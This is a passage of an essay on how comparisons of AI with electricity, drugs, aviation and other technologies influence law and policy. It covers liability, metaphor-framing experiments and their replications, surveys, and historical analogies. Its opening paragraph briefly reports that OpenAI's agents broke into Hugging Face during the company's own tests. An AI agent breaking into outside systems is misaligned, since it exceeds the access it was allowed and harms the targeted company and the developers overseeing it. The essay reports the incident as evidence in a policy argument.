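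The institute's result and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents are also evidence against describing AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the companies noticed their agents' misbehaviour, paused and tightened access, as people do with other dangerous machinery. That is a fair defence of the claim that people can stay in control. It doesn't support another claim in the 2025 essay, that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, because the attack began in OpenAI's own tests.

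### Existing law, liability and competition

In politics, people who compare AI with ordinary technology usually argue that ordinary law is enough. Marc Andreessen, the investor who co-founded Netscape, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the law already forbids most of the bad things anyone would do with AI, such as robbing a bank or hacking into the Pentagon. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had called AI "the new electricity", opposed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have exposed developers of large models to lawsuits if they neglected safety. He compared models to electric motors and argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

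Existing law can work well for familiar harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal did not need an AI law to reject the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Unfamiliar harms are harder for the law to deal with. The main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally break into a computer, but apparently nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. A negligence lawsuit would be more promising, but the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected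 loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend $100 million to remove the danger, although doing so would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

The history of electricity also gives Ng less support than his example suggests. *The Old AI*, an essay by two writers who say they are not historians and may have made mistakes, describes how deaths and fires led to strict rules. New York made companies bury their power lines, and for a time in 1889 and 1890 most of the city's electrical system was off. Insurers had issued wiring rules in 1881 and charged less for buildings that followed them. By 1898 Underwriters Laboratories was testing devices and publishing a list of the ones it approved. Makers of electrical goods therefore faced safety standards of their own, and the law did not apply only after someone misused a motor.

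The same episode suggests that companies may use safety concerns against their competitors. Edison's company sold direct current, and Edison used the deaths to argue for banning his rivals' alternating current. Vice-President JD Vance raised a similar suspicion at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a large established company requests a safety rule, governments should ask whom it benefits. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that start-ups would not depend on a few large suppliers. The White House Accord of September 2026 continued this approach by relying on companies' voluntary promises.

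But the administration has not consistently defended existing law. The Action Plan told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for theories of liability that unduly burdened AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for legislation to override many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures does not support a general objection to AI laws. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Most American law on negligence and defective products is state law, so if Congress overrode state rules on AI too broadly, it could remove much of the existing law that is supposed to make new rules unnecessary.

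## Whether comparisons change decisions

Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors while opposing a bill, and Kevin Hassett compared them to drugs while the White House was drafting an order. It isn't obvious that either comparison changed anyone's decision. Someone who already dislikes a law can look for a comparison that makes it seem foolish, and an official can use one to explain a choice made for other reasons. Psychologists have tried to measure the influence of comparisons through experiments, and historians have looked for it in records of past decisions.

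### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiment is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. A later phrase repeated the image, describing crime as either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was identical, including figures showing that murders had risen from 330 to more than 500 a year. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and reform, such as better schools.

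Of the students who read a report describing crime as a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read a version describing it as a virus. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent pointed to the metaphor. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

In later experiments, changing a single word in the opening sentence still made a difference, with 71 per cent choosing enforcement after "beast" and 54 per cent after "virus". The words had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. When it came first, 40 per cent of the "beast" group wanted to investigate the police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the "virus" group. When it came last, the figures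 were 31 and 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret the facts that follow. In their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

### The failed replications

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four similar experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with analyses covering 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. The researchers added a group who read that crime was a "problem", to see what people thought without either metaphor. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement.

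None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Two of the experiments also asked people for their views before they read the report. People moved towards enforcement whichever word they read, so the news that crime was rising evidently mattered more than the metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. People had rated it 59 in the earlier research but 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform and combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one. In the combined data, enforcement was the first choice of 34.0 per cent of the "beast"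 group and 29.6 per cent of the "virus" group. Under the old classification, the same answers give 54 per cent for "beast" and 61 per cent for "virus", which is the opposite of the original finding.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason to reclassify the policy, but a result that reverses when one answer is relabelled is fragile. In a cleaner test, they asked 521 people to choose between more police patrols and better education. In the "beast" group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the "virus" group. They counted this as a success because 54.4 per cent of all answers matched the metaphor, more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Comparing the two groups directly gives less convincing evidence, because the gap is 7.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the true effect could be large or zero.

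A German study has the same weakness. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) analysed answers from 115 people, about a quarter of whom proposed an equal mix of enforcement and reform. When the researchers left out the mixed answers, they found the expected effect, but only with a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in one direction. They called the replication a success, although the effect was not statistically significant when they counted the mixed answers using the original experiment's method.

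A credible estimate for the effect of a one-word metaphor is about five percentage points, far below the 18 points found in the first experiment, and the true effect may be zero. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought the metaphor made more difference than being a Republican or a Democrat. By 2015 they estimated its effect at 5 to 7 points, while Republicans' support for enforcement was 10 to 20 points higher than other people's.

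Five points could still decide a close vote, and campaigners repeat a comparison many times. Steen and colleagues also suggest that metaphors may matter more when people need them to understand the subject, which is more likely with AI than with crime. On the other hand, the students in the first experiment read one metaphor and had nothing at stake, while officials who write AI policy usually hear several competing comparisons and have advisers who can point out the flaws in each.

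### Framing experiments on AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults. All participants read that analysts saw such a race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read an article arguing that America had to stay ahead, that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity. The articles mostly had little effect, although the one about war reduced support for spending more on military AI. Because every participant had read the words "arms race", the survey could not measure the effect of those words.

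In a 2004 experiment, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had pairs of people play a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. About two-thirds cooperated at first when the researchers called it the "Community Game", but only about one-third did when they called it the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues reported in 2012 that a similar effect vanished when one player moved first and the other could see the move. The name therefore seems to change what players expect of each other more than what they want. Talk of an arms race could likewise change what governments expect of their rivals, although governments can spy on each other, while the players had little information besides the name.

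*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's potential for catastrophe, its present-day harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is partly reassuring for people who fear that comparing AI with nuclear weapons will distract the public from problems such as biased hiring software. But warning of catastrophe is different from comparing AI with another technology, and people who are worried won't necessarily support a particular law.

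### What Americans compare AI to

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) asked 12,933 Americans, about a thousand in each of 12 months, to come up with the best metaphor for how AI works. They kept 11,790 answers after discarding the rest, including those that seemed to have been written by a chatbot. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

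| Comparison | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator | 10% |
| A brain | 10% |
| A search engine | 9% |
| An assistant | 8% |
| A robot | 8% |
| A genie or fortune teller | 4% |
| A teacher | 3% |
| A friend | 2% |
| A god | 1% |
| A thief | 0.5% |

Over the period, the share of answers that described AI as if it were human rose by 34 per cent. More people compared it to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine.

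Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to adopt it, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Age, sex, race, the date of the survey and how much people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust and 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and scores for how warm, competent and human they made AI sound raised these figures to 21 and 18 per cent.

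This does not show that the metaphors caused the trust. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may come to distrust AI and therefore call it a thief. A good experience with a chatbot might likewise produce both trust and a friendly comparison. The researchers surveyed new people each month, so they could not see whether anyone's metaphor changed before their trust did.

In the national survey, people whose metaphors made AI sound competent trusted it more, but an experiment suggests that such metaphors may sometimes make people view AI less favorably. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues gave 260 people different descriptions of the same travel-planning chatbot, which a person was secretly operating. Participants rated it better after using it if the description had suggested low competence, apparently because it then exceeded their expectations.

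None of the 20 types is a nuclear weapon, an airliner or a medicine. The question was about how AI works, which invites people to think of machines and helpers more than dangers. Still, the answers give little reason to think that the comparisons in this report affect policy by first persuading the public. If they do affect policy, it is probably by influencing the few people who draft and approve the rules.

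### Influence and justification

Historians face the same problem when a leader cites the past, because the leader may have learned from it or may only be using it to defend a decision. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tried to distinguish the two in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of why the United States sent large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. If officials had used historical comparisons only to persuade the public, they would have had little reason to mention them to one another. Khong examined records of private meetings and interviewed former officials, and found that officials had often discussed earlier wars among themselves, above all Korea.

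He then asked whether the comparison explained the details of the decision. A general wish to stop communism could explain why President Johnson went to war, but not why he chose a gradual build-up over much heavier bombing. The comparison with Korea could explain both. American troops had saved South Korea in 1950, but when they advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war. Officials who had Korea in mind would therefore want to fight in Vietnam without provoking China.

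Khong's argument is persuasive but not conclusive. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, so Johnson could have feared it without thinking of Korea. He also wanted to protect his domestic programme from the cost of a larger war. Khong's evidence is strongest where officials explained their reasoning in private and kept using the comparison despite objections. One objector, the senior diplomat George Ball, pointed out in 1964 that South Korea had had a stable government, a UN mandate and a clear invasion to resist, while South Vietnam had none of these.

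Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wanted officials to make lists like Ball's routinely. In *Thinking in Time* (1986) they advise decision-makers to write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to list the similarities and differences between the present case and the past one. One of their examples is the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. Officials did not know whether the new virus would spread, but many feared a repeat of 1918, when influenza killed about half a million Americans. The health secretary warned in a note of a million deaths, roughly the toll of 1918 scaled up for a population twice as large. A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which can treat the pneumonia that often follows flu and were not available to doctors in 1918.

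Neustadt and May also recommend a question from Russell Alexander, a doctor who advised the government that year. He asked what new information would make officials switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. An official who compares AI with nuclear weapons could similarly say in advance what evidence would make the comparison inappropriate. Someone who can't name any is probably using the comparison as a slogan.

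### Three tests for a policy

Khong had access to the kind of minutes and memos that governments and companies have mostly not released for AI. Three questions can still help readers judge a comparison's influence from public documents.

1. Did the comparison come before the decision? If it appeared only afterwards, it cannot have caused the decision. If it came first, it may have, but the decision-maker might already have made up their mind.

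2. Did the design take over features that only the source domain explains? A rule that models need testing before release could come from medicine, aviation or common sense. Teachers who suspect two pupils of copying look for the same odd mistakes, and a borrowed feature that fits AI badly is good evidence for the same reason.

3. Did rival comparisons lead to different designs? If people who think of drugs and people who think of stockbrokers write the same rule, the comparison made little difference.

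The 1976 vaccination programme passes the first two tests, since officials thought of the 1918 flu pandemic before they decided, and little else could explain the forecast of a million deaths. The results for AI are more mixed.

| Policy and comparison | Came first? | Features that only the source explains | Rival comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and product safety law | Yes | CE marks, notified bodies, and a first draft without rules for general-purpose models | American proposals modelled on drug approval rely on an agency's permission instead |
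| UN scientific panel and the IPCC | Yes | Reports that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive" | No clear test |
| Anthropic's safety levels and biosafety levels | Yes | Numbered levels, each with its own containment | Its 2026 framework, published with a comparison to aviation, relies on outside evaluators, but the company had also learned more by then |
| President Trump's June 2026 order and drug approval | Yes | None | Opponents used the same comparison to attack the plan |

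The AI Act offers the strongest evidence that a comparison changed a decision. Product law sorts goods by their intended use, and the Act's first draft left out general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. This is the sort of copied mistake that the second question is about. Even so, the comparison may not be why the EU treated AI as a product. The EU has wide powers to regulate goods sold across its internal market, which gave its officials a legal reason to do so whether or not they found the comparison convincing.

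The comparison with FINRA preceded the White House Accord by months, but almost none of FINRA's design appears in the accord. Comparisons seem to have had more influence where an institution could adapt its existing rules than where someone proposed a new regulator that others could reject.

### Choosing a comparison that fits

People may also choose the comparison that suits a position or interest they already have. A company that wants few rules can compare its product with electricity, and one that could easily meet strict rules can compare it with an airliner. The comparison and the policy would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

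Research on how people talk about AI often leaves open the possibility that they describe its risks to suit policies they already favor. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk narrow the policies that governments consider. They compare one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and critics of present harms. Each story fits its camp's recommendations, but such a comparison cannot show which came first. They also cite a 2023 study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which different interest groups described the issues differently. We would expect this if interests determine the description, but people in different jobs may also honestly notice different things.

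A better sign of sincerity is that a speaker accepts the inconvenient parts of a comparison. Dario Amodei partly does this in his comparison of AI with aviation, since his proposal would let the government block his own company's models.

A comparison can also have an effect its author did not want. Hassett's comparison with drug approval gave opponents a short name for what they disliked, and the order President Trump signed was less demanding of developers than the draft. David Sacks and others objected to the plan itself, so they might have weakened it anyway. But if the comparison did influence the order, it probably weakened the order.
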